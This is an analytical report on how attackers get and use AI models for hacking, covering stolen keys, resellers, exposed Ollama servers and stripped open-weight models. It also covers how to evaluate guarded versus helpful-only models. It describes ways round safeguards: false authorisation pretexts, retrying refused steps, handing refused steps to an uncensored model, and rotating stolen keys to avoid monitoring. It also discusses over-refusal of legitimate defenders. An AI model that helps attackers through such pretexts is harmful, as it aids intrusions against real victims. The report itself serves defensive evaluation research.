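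Buyers can be cheated in this market too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Claude accounts and sold them to other resellers. Okta warns that buyers may not notice such a substitution when they buy, and that resellers can read every prompt and may sell the prompts. An attacker who buys from a reseller could be giving the reseller a full record of the attack.

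GTG-50021 presumably used Claude's name as bait because people wanted Claude. Those people may not have wanted it for crime, since an honest programmer might fall for the same offer.

### What attackers did with stolen keys

Anthropic's cases give a better idea of what attackers do with this access. GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist working alone, attacked European parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets.

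Claude helped an activist develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites. The activist also built and published a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data, which let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Doing all this alone in a month required a capable model that would comply through many steps.

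The stolen keys also helped GTG-50029 keep its access. The activist rotated among them and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners, which made the activity harder to notice. Cancelling one key wouldn't have stopped the campaign. Stolen keys are still less dependable than holding a model's weights, because the activist had to keep finding keys that worked.

Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and spent about three weeks using it against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says that a stolen key gives thieves something to sell, computing at the victim's expense, and cover, because their activity appears to come from the key's owner.

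GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies before turning to the AI industry, and had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The attacker then stole keys to several developers' models from an AI company, switched to using them for further attacks, and targeted about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days.

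GTG-50020 already had free access to production models under somebody else's name, and still wanted the unreleased one. The most natural explanation is that the attacker expected the new model to be better. Cheap computing and a hidden identity can't easily explain the interest, since the attacker already had both.

But an unreleased model might have fewer safeguards. Developers give helpful-only versions to some outside testers, and the first company GTG-50020 robbed ran automated AI evaluations. Anthropic reports that some groups target evaluators and trusted-access programmes to reach restricted models. Anthropic doesn't say which version GTG-50020 was looking for, so the attacker may have wanted greater capability, fewer refusals or both. A financially motivated criminal might also have planned to sell access.

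### Why anyone would pay for a guarded model

People who buy or steal access to Claude could instead use a model stripped of its refusals, where they would face no bans and need no cover story. Their choice of Claude suggests that they value capability more than freedom from refusal. But there are several simpler explanations, and some of them account for a good part of the demand.

Thieves don't pay for the AI access they steal, so they might as well take the most expensive model available, perhaps without thinking much about whether it will refuse requests. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that thieves can cost a victim as much as $46,000 a day. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* predicts that the incentive to steal will grow as models become more powerful and expensive.

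The long simulated attack that costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the official price would cost roughly $4 to $13 at the rates of Poison Claude, a reseller. The same attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A buyer might therefore prefer discounted Opus to GLM-5.2 on price alone, but price can't explain preferring it to DeepSeek, which also refuses very little hacking work.

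Stolen computing can also run models other than Claude. Mitchell describes an intruder who set up AI services in a victim's cloud account and asked for more of the graphics processors that models run on. Someone with enough of these processors could run an open-weight model at the victim's expense and face no refusals.

Cover explains even less about why attackers would want a key to Claude in particular. It is a good reason to use another person's key instead of opening an account, but someone who runs a model privately doesn't need to hide from its developer. The need for cover is a drawback of using a monitored model, and these attackers accepted it.

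SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, appears to have run open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. This kept its requests away from the monitoring on commercial services. The group steals research from medical and military institutions, and may care more about secrecy than about having the best model. The case doesn't show that the group wanted fewer refusals, since it may have used the models as released.

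The most serious problem with using market demand as evidence is that many buyers aren't attackers. People in China often can't get American frontier models legally, and Okta found that Chinese-language resellers appear to be more numerous and much larger than the English-language criminal ones. Most of their customers probably want help with ordinary work such as programming, where refusals hardly matter, so the doubling of prices is weak evidence of what attackers want. Anthropic's cases are better evidence because the users were clearly committing crimes, but there are only a few cases.

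Products that promise no refusals also have a large audience. According to Information Security Buzz, the Mixtral version of WormGPT had about 7,500 subscribers on Telegram, more than eight times as many users as Poison Claude. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because Poison Claude is one of many resellers, the figures are from different years, and some of the 7,500 may have followed the bot without paying. Still, they are evidence that criminals care about refusals.

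Perhaps the two groups of customers want different things. A beginner who wants a scam email may ask for it openly, be refused and look for WormGPT. Writing that email doesn't require a frontier model. An attacker like GTG-50029, who is breaking into dozens of organisations, needs a model that can do difficult technical work for hours. Such an attacker can usually describe each step in a way the model will accept.

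The more skilled group may not lose much by choosing Claude. The Opus and Sonnet models gave many attackers most of the help they wanted, so a buyer could get both high capability and fairly few refusals. Their choice shows that the refusals on those models weren't troublesome enough to make a weaker model attractive, but not that they would put up with stricter safeguards, like the ones that made Z.ai give up on Fable.

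## Whether developers' reports show what attackers in general use

Most of the evidence that attackers use guarded models comes from the companies that run those models. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, and Google can see how they use Gemini, but neither can see how somebody uses GLM-5.3 on a rented server. A developer also misses some of the misuse on its own platform and publishes only part of what it catches. For instance, the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were only some of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity during the year.

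However many cases these reports contain, they can't tell us what share of attackers use production models. An invented example shows why.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, of whom 300 use one developer's hosted production models and 700 run open-weight models themselves. The developer detects 20% of the first group and none of the second, so it reports 60 cases, all on production models. A reader might conclude that nearly all attackers use production models, when only 30% do.

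The table changes the invented numbers one or two at a time:

| What is different | Use hosted models | Run their own | Detection rate | Cases reported | Reported cases on production models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 20% | 60 | 100% |
| Most attackers prefer hosted models | 700 | 300 | 20% | 140 | 100% |
| 100 attackers leave for private models | 200 | 800 | 20% | 40 | 100% |
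| The developer gets better at detection | 300 | 700 | 30% | 90 | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row because the developer can detect only people who use its models. The number of cases changes, but for too many possible reasons to show much about what attackers in general use. In the third row, reported misuse falls by a third when 100 attackers move to models that nobody monitors. In the fourth row, it rises by half although attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

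The choice of which cases to publish adds another distortion. If the developer writes up only the ten most striking of its 60 cases, readers will probably overestimate the typical attacker's skill. But the most careful attackers may never get caught, so the reports could also leave out some of the most skilled.

The reports are much better evidence for a narrower claim, that at least some serious attackers find guarded models worth using. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, used Claude when anyone could download a capable open-weight model for free. No amount of hidden activity elsewhere could change that, but the reports don't show that attackers *mostly* use guarded models.

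### What developers gain from their reports

Developers have reasons both to understate misuse and to exaggerate it. A case in which Claude helped spies is embarrassing for Anthropic and could lead to regulation. But a dramatic case advertises how powerful the model is and how closely the company watches it, and may help sell the company's products. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the company's November threat report, promises in a single sentence to explain attackers' shift to autonomous attacks and how a Google product defends against them.

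These interests probably affect claims about how much the AI achieved more than claims about which AI was used. Anthropic's and Google's reports mostly describe criminals using Claude and Gemini, even though both companies compete with open-weight models and would benefit if people thought criminals preferred those. A company is unlikely to invent evidence that its own product helped a spy, so the reports seem fairly reliable on whether the misuse happened.

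Sceptics object that outsiders cannot check the details of these reports. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) write that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that neither these companies nor AI developers generally release the data behind their reports. They also cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The rebuttal suggests that the AI often failed and may not have made much difference.

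Anthropic had itself reported Claude's errors and the small number of successful break-ins, so the two sides seem to disagree less about what happened than about how impressive it was. The objection is a good reason to be wary of Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, which depends on records only Anthropic has, but a weaker reason to doubt that the group used Claude.

### What people say on criminal forums

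Underground forums can reveal AI use that developers can't see, because a criminal who runs a private model can talk about it there as freely as one who uses ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues picked out 97,895 discussions mentioning AI from a collection of forum posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The discussions began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and read 3,203 of them. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and chose another 575 discussions to read.

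Most of the forum users who had taken up AI were using mainstream products. Services like WormGPT attracted a lot of excited talk, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that people were succeeding with them. They also cite an earlier study of 160 forum discussions, which found very little successful use of AI products made for crime.

Talk of these products declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some began to share longer-lasting jailbreaks for open-weight models, but these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and were generally much worse.

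From January 2026, Claude spread quickly on the forums as a programming tool, just as it did in ordinary companies. Forum users overwhelmingly wanted it to write the kind of code any business needs. Safeguards are unlikely to block such requests, so a criminal who makes them would gain almost nothing from a helpful-only model. Even a perfect count of the attackers using each model would therefore overstate how many had got past a safeguard.

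This is the best independent evidence that attackers mostly use production models, but it mainly covers low-level criminals. Anyone can join the forums in the study, and the researchers warn that they couldn't see invitation-only groups, larger threat actors or people who communicate only in private. Someone with a good private model might also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if criminals had found something that worked very well, others would have started selling tools and guides for it on the forums. That argument is reasonable for criminals who want to make money from each other, but it doesn't apply to a spy agency, which wouldn't sell its methods.

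The study's conclusion about open-weight models may also be out of date. Its data end several weeks before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which performed nearly as well as the best closed model from April in Anthropic's exploit tests.

### Logs that attackers left behind

Investigators sometimes obtain an attacker's own records. Coding agents such as Claude Code log the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and some attackers have exposed these logs online by mistake. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) analyses many of them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says the analysis found that hackers of all skill levels get help from "mostly closed AI models".

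Cisco Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the logs. Users usually simply said that they owned the equipment or had permission, and the model complied. This finding supports what Anthropic and Google have reported about pretexts, and it comes from a company that doesn't run Claude or Gemini.

The logs also contain a clear case of an attacker leaving a guarded model because it refused to help. A Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram and handle cryptocurrency. After a long time trying to persuade the guarded model, the hacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The hacker's AI agent then copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. Talos doesn't identify the uncensored model or say who was running it, so the hacker may or may not have been self-hosting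 it.

Another attacker kept using a model after it began refusing requests. This person understood little about programming and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which could be used together to knock websites offline. The model built a basic tool for doing this before it became suspicious. It then repeatedly refused to improve the tool, while the attacker insisted that the televisions were simulated.

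Talos' conclusion that safeguards "did not provide much protection" appears to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who think safeguards have made it significantly harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale. The two teams probably studied different people. Someone who can get help by saying "this is my server" has no need to ask for a jailbreak on a forum. People who gave up after a few refusals would leave short logs, or none, so Talos' collection probably overrepresents those who succeeded.

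The collection also probably overrepresents users of hosted models. Talos says it could do the research because cloud-based AI tools leave these logs behind. An attacker who ran a private model through another program might leave nothing that Talos would recognise. Talos also doesn't publish a count of attackers by model, so readers can't convert "mostly" into a percentage.

An investigation from June 2026 recovered an even fuller record. According to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, it found logs of more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The logs included the attacker's prompts, the models' reasoning and any policy violations the software had recorded. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* names the investigators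 as OpenAnalysis and says they received the hacked computer for analysis.

This kind of evidence answers much of the sceptics' objection, because the investigators didn't have to rely on what Anthropic or OpenAI reported. But they could recover the logs only because the attacker had installed both agents on that computer. If the attacker had used it only to relay traffic, as attackers often do with hacked machines, the investigators would have learned much less about the AI.

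### Open-weight models in real attacks

Some attackers use models that no developer can monitor. SecurityBrief Asia, reporting on Google's September research, says that attackers use both commercial and open-weight models to study vulnerabilities, build early versions of exploits and write malware. It does not report how much they use each kind of model.

Malware that calls a model while running can be unusually good evidence of which model an attacker uses, because investigators can often read the model's name in the code. In November 2025, Google reported the first examples it had found. One was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russia-linked group APT28 used. It uses open-weight models on Hugging Face to generate Windows commands that collect a victim's files (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Another, PROMPTFLUX, uses Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour so that antivirus software won't recognise it.

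Google has also described HONESTCUE, which gets code from Gemini to help it avoid detection, and PromptSpy, the Android malware that uses Gemini to work out where to tap. Of Google's four examples, three use Gemini and one uses open-weight models. But Google chose the examples, and it can presumably find malware that sends requests to Google's servers more easily than other malware. APT28 did not run the open-weight models privately, since Hugging Face hosted them and could have cut off access.

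Attackers can also use a model running on a stranger's computer. Many people run open-weight models with a program called Ollama, which doesn't require a password by default. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting can expose an Ollama server to the internet. Clark's *LLMjacking evolved* (2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries. Attackers could use these servers for free, but the count doesn't show how many do.

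In June 2026, Clark's team at the security company Sysdig watched someone run an automated hacking tool on an exposed Ollama server. The person had built the tool to look for flaws, write exploits and try to break in, with a model making the decisions. It ran for about eight and a half hours and returned two days later. Over this time, it requested at least seven models by name. Three were older commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama doesn't supply. The other four were open-weight, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 stripped of its refusals, which the tool named in its first requests.

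Clark infers that the operator had redirected the tool from paid services to a free server, so the operator seems to have left the commercial models mainly to save money. The request for a Llama model with its refusals removed suggests that the operator also cared about refusals. At every stage, the tool's prompts still said that the work was authorised, which would be unnecessary for a model whose refusals had been fully removed. The other open-weight models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the operator avoided monitoring but had to use much less capable models.

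This person may not have been an attacker. All the targets were on private practice networks, and Clark says the tool could have a legitimate use, although taking someone else's computing power is illegal. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes a clearer case from 2026, in which somebody used an exposed model against a real target until Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. In March, someone else connected an exposed server to a package of more than 150 hacking tools.

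According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, attackers look for such servers because commercial providers close accounts that they link to malicious activity, and because paying leaves a trail. Borrowing a server avoids both problems and requires no hardware, but the attacker loses access once the owner notices and closes the server to outsiders. Attackers who borrow servers neither use hosted models nor run their own, so the invented example's division of attackers into those two groups was incomplete.

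### Whether banned state groups moved to private models

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* asserts that banned state groups often switch to models they run themselves. If so, a developer's reports would no longer cover the attackers who matter most. Each ban would make the problem look smaller, even though the group continued its attacks with its own models.

The closest documented cases each lack part of this. APT28, a state group, used open-weight models, but Hugging Face was hosting them. UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group that apparently ran open-weight models in hacked cloud accounts, fits better. But the reported advantage was avoiding monitoring, which isn't evidence that the group had lost an account. The Spanish-speaking hacker in Talos' logs did switch to an uncensored model, but because of refusals, and Talos doesn't link that person to any state.

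Some banned users have instead used Claude. The developer of the platform for the chikungunya research was back on it within days, and the Kenyan political operation that OpenAI had reported to Anthropic was also using it. Talos' claim is plausible, but the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that some state groups use open-weight models. It doesn't show that bans caused them to switch, or that most banned groups have switched.

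### The exploit that Google couldn't trace to a model

Investigators can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI without knowing which model. This happened with the previously unknown flaw, or "zero-day", that Google reported in May 2026. Several criminals were planning together to exploit it against many victims at once. Google found the exploit, told the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

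Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The style of the exploit code is strong evidence that a model helped write it, but the evidence that a model helped find the flaw is more indirect. The software's developer had added an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second login step. Traditional scanning tools look for problems like crashes and tend to miss this kind of mistake, while a language model can detect that the code doesn't do what its author intended. But a person reading the code carefully could also have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

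Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, so the company would probably have missed the case if it had looked only at its own platform. Its report also draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, which looks into break-ins whatever tools the attacker used. Google's November edition also covers the misuse of other companies' AI. These reports are therefore broader than Anthropic's, although Google still sees far more detail when the attacker uses Gemini.

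In the invented example, we couldn't place the criminals behind this exploit in either group. The code's style can suggest that a model wrote it, but not which one, because many models write in much the same style. A more careful criminal would also have deleted the textbook-like explanations that pointed to an AI.

Incident responders often face the same difficulty. In May 2026, Clark's team documented an intrusion in which an AI agent went from one known flaw to an internal database in four steps. The investigators could follow the agent's actions but couldn't see the system the model was running on.

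### What a real estimate would need

Developers could find out how much misuse they miss on their own platforms. Anthropic, for example, could have testers imitate attackers on ordinary accounts and count how many its monitoring catches. In the invented example, it would catch about 20% of them, so 60 detected cases would imply about 300 attackers in total.

If two developers shared their lists of attackers, they could make a similar estimate from the overlap. Suppose one has detected 60 attackers and the other 50, with ten on both lists. The first developer has caught ten of the second's 50, or 20%. If its 60 are also 20% of all attackers, there are again about 300 in total. This works only if the attackers use both services and the two companies detect them independently. Neither condition is likely to be quite true, so the estimate would be rough.

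No such method would find the 700 attackers with private models. To find them, researchers would need to start from attacks instead of accounts. A large incident-response firm could record whether the attacker used AI in each break-in it investigates, and if so, which model and where it ran. Police who seize criminals' computers could do the same, and would probably learn more, because a seized computer may contain private models as well as logs from hosted ones. Hughes and colleagues suggest interviewing members of the criminal forums, which could reveal uses that people don't post about.

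These sources would miss some attackers too, since police presumably catch the careless ones more often. In many cases, nobody would be able to identify the model. Suppose a firm investigates 100 AI-assisted break-ins and finds that 30 used production models, 10 used private ones and 60 used models it can't identify. The share using production models could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. If the firm left out the unknown cases, it would report 75%, a much more precise figure than the evidence allows.

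Researchers would also have to decide what to count. An attacker might use Claude for a month of ordinary programming and a stripped model for the ten requests that Claude refuses. Researchers who counted hours of work would conclude that this attacker relied mainly on a production model, even though the attack might have failed without the stripped one.

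## Which test condition matches which attacker and defender

Knowing exactly which models attackers use wouldn't show how much those models help them. A spy who uses Claude might do nearly as well as someone with a helpful-only model, or might get almost no help, depending on how often Claude refuses and how the spy responds. So the three views differ partly over which version of a model, tested in what way, comes closest to what a given person can actually use.

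### What persistence does to a refusal rate

Suppose that a job takes n steps and that the model refuses any one request with probability r. If the user can try each step k times, all k tries fail with probability r^k. The user therefore gets an answer to that step with probability 1 − r^k, and to every step with probability (1 − r^k)^n. Let s be the model's success rate on the whole job when it complies throughout. Then:

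chance of finishing = s × (1 − r^k)^n

Take some invented numbers: ten steps, and a model that refuses 30% of requests. A user who tries each step once gets through all ten only about 3% of the time, because a single refusal ends the job. A user who tries each step up to three times gets through about 76% of the time. The table adds invented success rates of 0.8 for a strong model and 0.4 for a weaker one that never refuses:

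| Model | Refusal rate | Tries per step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, guarded | 0.3 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Strong, guarded | 0.3 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Strong, guarded | 0.3 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Weaker, never refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Strong, helpful-only | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

With three tries, the user of the guarded model does better than a user of the weaker unrestricted model and gets about three quarters of what the helpful-only model would give. With two tries, the weaker model is the better choice.

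The formula doesn't include the user's intent, so persistence helps defenders as much as attackers. A security team with time to reword its requests also reaches 0.61. A team in the middle of an intrusion may have time for only one try at each step, in which case it reaches only 0.02. The automated defensive agents that Campbell and colleagues worry about may also get only one try, so even a low refusal rate would often stop them. If a model refused 5% of requests, an agent with one try per step would get through ten steps only 60% of the time. With two tries per step, it would get through 98% of the time, and a programmer can usually give an agent a second try.

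OpenAI argues that an attacker's effort grows exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak. In a simple model where each step has the same chance of refusal, this is true only if a refusal forces the attacker to start over. At a 30% refusal rate, an attacker who must start over needs about 35 attempts at the job, on average, to complete ten steps and over 1,200 to complete 20. An attacker who can retry just the refused step needs about 14 requests for ten steps and 29 for 20. Long jobs are therefore much harder to complete if the developer can make the attacker lose earlier progress after a refusal.

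### Refusal and success measured separately

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measured both parts of the formula for ten recent models. They built 430 tasks from known software flaws and hacking-competition problems. For each task, they separately asked each model to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept and write a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that needed less work to become an attack. The researchers counted requests for explanations, and for proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, as safe. They counted all other requests as risky.

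Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests. They succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

The results for Opus 5.5 show why compliance and success need separate scores. It complied with 37.6% of the safe requests, the lowest share of any model, but when it complied it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8. A low overall score could mean that a model is weak or that it is strong but often refuses, and the consequences are very different if somebody gets around the refusals.

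The companies' external filters or a switch to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Because the filters acted first, the test can't show how often the models would have refused on their own. The test also ran each request only once per model, usually without explaining who was asking. The results therefore apply to someone who asks plainly and gives up if refused, which fits many honest defenders better than a determined attacker.

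### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that each try is independent. Sometimes that is nearly true, as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose occasional refusals went away when testers asked again. But a model may refuse some steps every time. If 5% of steps are like that, a ten-step task can succeed no more than 60% of the time, however often the user retries. Repeating the same request would probably not have helped with the five models that refused everything risky.

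A user can instead change the request, with mixed results. Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 tasks with four short explanations, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client. The explanations made little difference to three of the five models tested. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an explanation but only 20.8% with one of the four. Opus 5.5 still refused all the risky requests and became less willing to help with the safe ones. The same explanation can therefore get an attacker more help from one model and an honest defender less help from another.

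Bans also limit how long a user can keep retrying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each refusal carries a 5% chance of losing the account, and that the user keeps trying until banned. If the model refuses 30% of the time, the user still gets through ten steps 81% of the time. If it refuses 90% of the time, the user gets through only 2% of the time, because they collect many more refusals. Bans therefore do much more to stop attackers when the model also refuses often. Someone with a supply of stolen accounts can start again after a ban.

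The formula also treats a refused step as a failed one, but Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a model had left working attack code in its workspace before the refusal. All 12 involved the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which often did a lot of work first. GPT-6 Astra's service refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases, so the formula may miss fewer such cases with newer models.

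Finally, the user may have more than one model. Suppose the strong model in the table permanently refuses three of the ten steps, and the user gives those to the weaker one. If all the steps are equally hard, the chance of finishing is about 0.65, slightly better than trying three times. The real chance would be lower, because refused steps are probably harder than average. The Spanish-speaking hacker in Cisco Talos' logs used roughly this arrangement, and Talos recommends the same one to defenders.

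How well it works depends on which piece the strong model supplies. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With the most dangerous kind of proof of concept, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. Proofs of concept with the lowest rating led to no successes. A filter that blocks only the last step may therefore come too late.

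### Which condition fits which user

No single test condition describes attackers in general. The table gives the closest match for six kinds of user, based on the evidence about what each can get:

| User | Closest test condition | Tries to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminal | A production model with simple pretexts and public jailbreaks, or a cheap "uncensored" service | A few |
| Organised criminal group | A slightly older production model with pretexts and task-splitting, plus a stripped open-weight model | Many, over several accounts |
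| State service | The same, plus private jailbreaks and open-weight models trained further for hacking | Many, over months |
| Ordinary defender | The newest production model, with honest requests | One or two in an emergency, more otherwise |
| Vetted defender | A refusal-reduced model with monitoring on | Several |
| Developer or official tester | A helpful-only model with the filters off | As many as the budget allows |

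The state service is the hardest to match to a test condition. Some state groups clearly used production models, and at least two used open-weight ones, but the most careful groups would leave little evidence of using either. A test for this row should probably include the kind of malicious training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, since a government could afford it.

Users can also move between rows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists compromised trusted identities among the threats its safeguards must handle. A criminal who takes over a vetted defender's account has the defender's model until somebody notices. An ordinary defender who downloads GLM-5.3, as Hugging Face did with an earlier version, moves much closer to the organised criminal's row.

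The helpful-only condition exactly matches only the last row, but for narrow requests it may closely match others. For example, a criminal who wants a phishing email gets about the same help from a model that never refuses as from one that doesn't recognise the email as phishing.

### How evaluators choose a condition

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must test in a way that matches both "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the model's expected use. These requirements can call for different test conditions. For example, the expected user of Fable 5.1 uses it with filters, while a capable misuse actor may have found a way past them.

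Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience, and it states which configuration it used. In its Astra card, OpenAI adds results from a helpful-only version for the most advanced biology tests. For simpler biology tests, it counts refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score on one test from 63% to 90%.

OpenAI also describes the attackers it has in mind, from mid-tier states to small groups that attack large numbers of poorly protected targets. It uses these descriptions to design its safeguards, but reports no separate capability test for each kind of attacker.

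Some evaluations do compare guarded and less guarded versions on the same tasks. The most useful one for defenders is in the Astra card, where OpenAI compares default access with Daybreak Blue, which removes the cyber filters for approved users. OpenAI's August announcement had given completion rates only for advanced offensive requests. The card adds more ordinary work:

| Task given to GPT-6 Astra | Default access | Daybreak Blue |
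|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 3.5% of the advanced offensive requests. This suggests that the "safety penalty" mostly disappears for approved defenders doing common work, though OpenAI chose the tasks and has an interest in the result. The rates also fit Saebo and colleagues' finding that nearly all refusals by closed models came from outside the model.

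The closest comparison for an attacker is OpenAI's CyberGym test, where the unpatched filters cut the best jailbreak's success rate from 83% to 10%. About one in eight of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded still did. If each task had taken 100 steps, with one try at each step, a filter that blocked only about 2% of steps would have had this effect. A filter that blocks few individual requests can therefore still stop most attacks that take many steps, provided that the attacker can't retry.

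Smaller studies separate willingness from ability by removing a model's refusals. *Willing but Unable* (2026) does this with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It checks that the edited models can still write valid code, because a researcher might otherwise mistake a model damaged by the edit for one that never had the skill. It then tests how the models' success at writing code with a deliberate security flaw depends on their size.

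*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports both how often a model refuses and how harmful its answers are when it complies. It warns that a developer can improve a model's safety score by adding a filter without making the model any less capable. Filters protect people as long as they work, but someone who steals or downloads the model gets it without them, so the score with filters on is a poor guide to the risk in that case.

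### Upper bound or forecast

The case for testing a helpful-only model is that safeguards change and can fail. A jailbreak may remove them for a while, and a stolen copy of the weights would have no filters. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the model could do without them. If a helpful-only version can't do something dangerous even with a lot of effort, the developer can worry much less about exactly how good the filters are.

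A helpful-only test gives an upper bound only in the sense that it removes the effect of refusals. It doesn't find everything the model can do. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could reveal more. The helpful-only version also doesn't always score highest. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35, while on two other biology tests the helpful-only version did slightly better. OpenAI reports the higher score for the protein test. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should test both versions, work hard to get the best performance from each, and assume the model can do somewhat more than the results show.

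Using the same score to forecast attacks is much harder to justify. Few attackers have the model, and jailbreaks take time and use up accounts. The tests also tend to give the model more resources than a typical criminal would. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, research tools and up to 64 assisting agents. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. This is strong evidence of what Astra can do, but it doesn't show how many people could have set up and paid for the same run.

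An attack also needs things other than a model. OpenAI writes that shortages of skill, people, hardware and money hold existing groups back, as does the need to avoid detection. Simulated networks with no active defenders can't test whether an attacker would avoid detection. Outside hacking, Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on a simulated influence campaign, and it scored in the range Anthropic associates with a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated.

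A helpful-only score may still be a fair forecast of what attackers can use later. Open-weight models have been matching the frontier's hacking ability after about four to seven months, and people can strip their refusals within days of release. So a score from a developer's internal model in December 2026 is probably a better guide to what a well-equipped criminal could use in the summer of 2027 than to what criminals are using now. This assumes that the gap stays the same and that developers keep publishing the weights of their best open models.

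### What a paired test would need

Most evaluations test only attack or only defence, and readers then compare results from different tasks and conditions. A paired test would give both sides the same software with the same flaws, which one side would try to exploit and the other would try to find and fix. Each side would use the model and safeguards that its kind of user has in practice. In a test of an organised group against an ordinary company, the attacking side might use GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed and make persistent requests to Opus, while the defending side makes honest requests to Fable.

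A paired test would also have to give attackers and defenders a realistic number of tries and amount of time. OpenAI already does part of this in its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. A paired test would need to limit defenders similarly, with less time during a simulated intrusion than during routine patching. It would also have to count bans of both attackers and defenders, including mistaken ones.

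The choice of tasks could easily decide the result. Every refusal would look justified in a test full of requests that Anthropic means always to block, such as ransomware, and mistaken in a test full of log analysis. A fair test would need both kinds of task, in proportions close to those of real work. Campbell and colleagues add that evaluators should count refusals and also measure how they affect the defender's results.

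The test would also need a baseline of what attackers could do without the model in question. For example, Anthropic used weaker models as a baseline when it judged the Amazon researchers' bypass.

Even with equal scores, the attacker would have an advantage, because it needs only one serious flaw and the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has 20 flaws and the attacker can exploit each unfixed one with a probability of 40%. If the defender independently fixes each flaw with a probability of 80%, the attacker still gets in about 81% of the time. If the defender fixes each with a probability of 95%, the attacker gets in about 33% of the time. A defender with the better model can therefore still lose, so the test should report break-ins as well as completed tasks.

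*CyberDualEval* comes closest to such a test, because it includes defensive and offensive tasks on the same software. But it has no patching task, no opponent and no persistent user. A developer would have trouble running the full version of the test alone, because the developer can switch off its own models' safeguards but not a rival's. A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute is better placed to run it, because developers already give the institute early access to their models and it also tests open-weight models.
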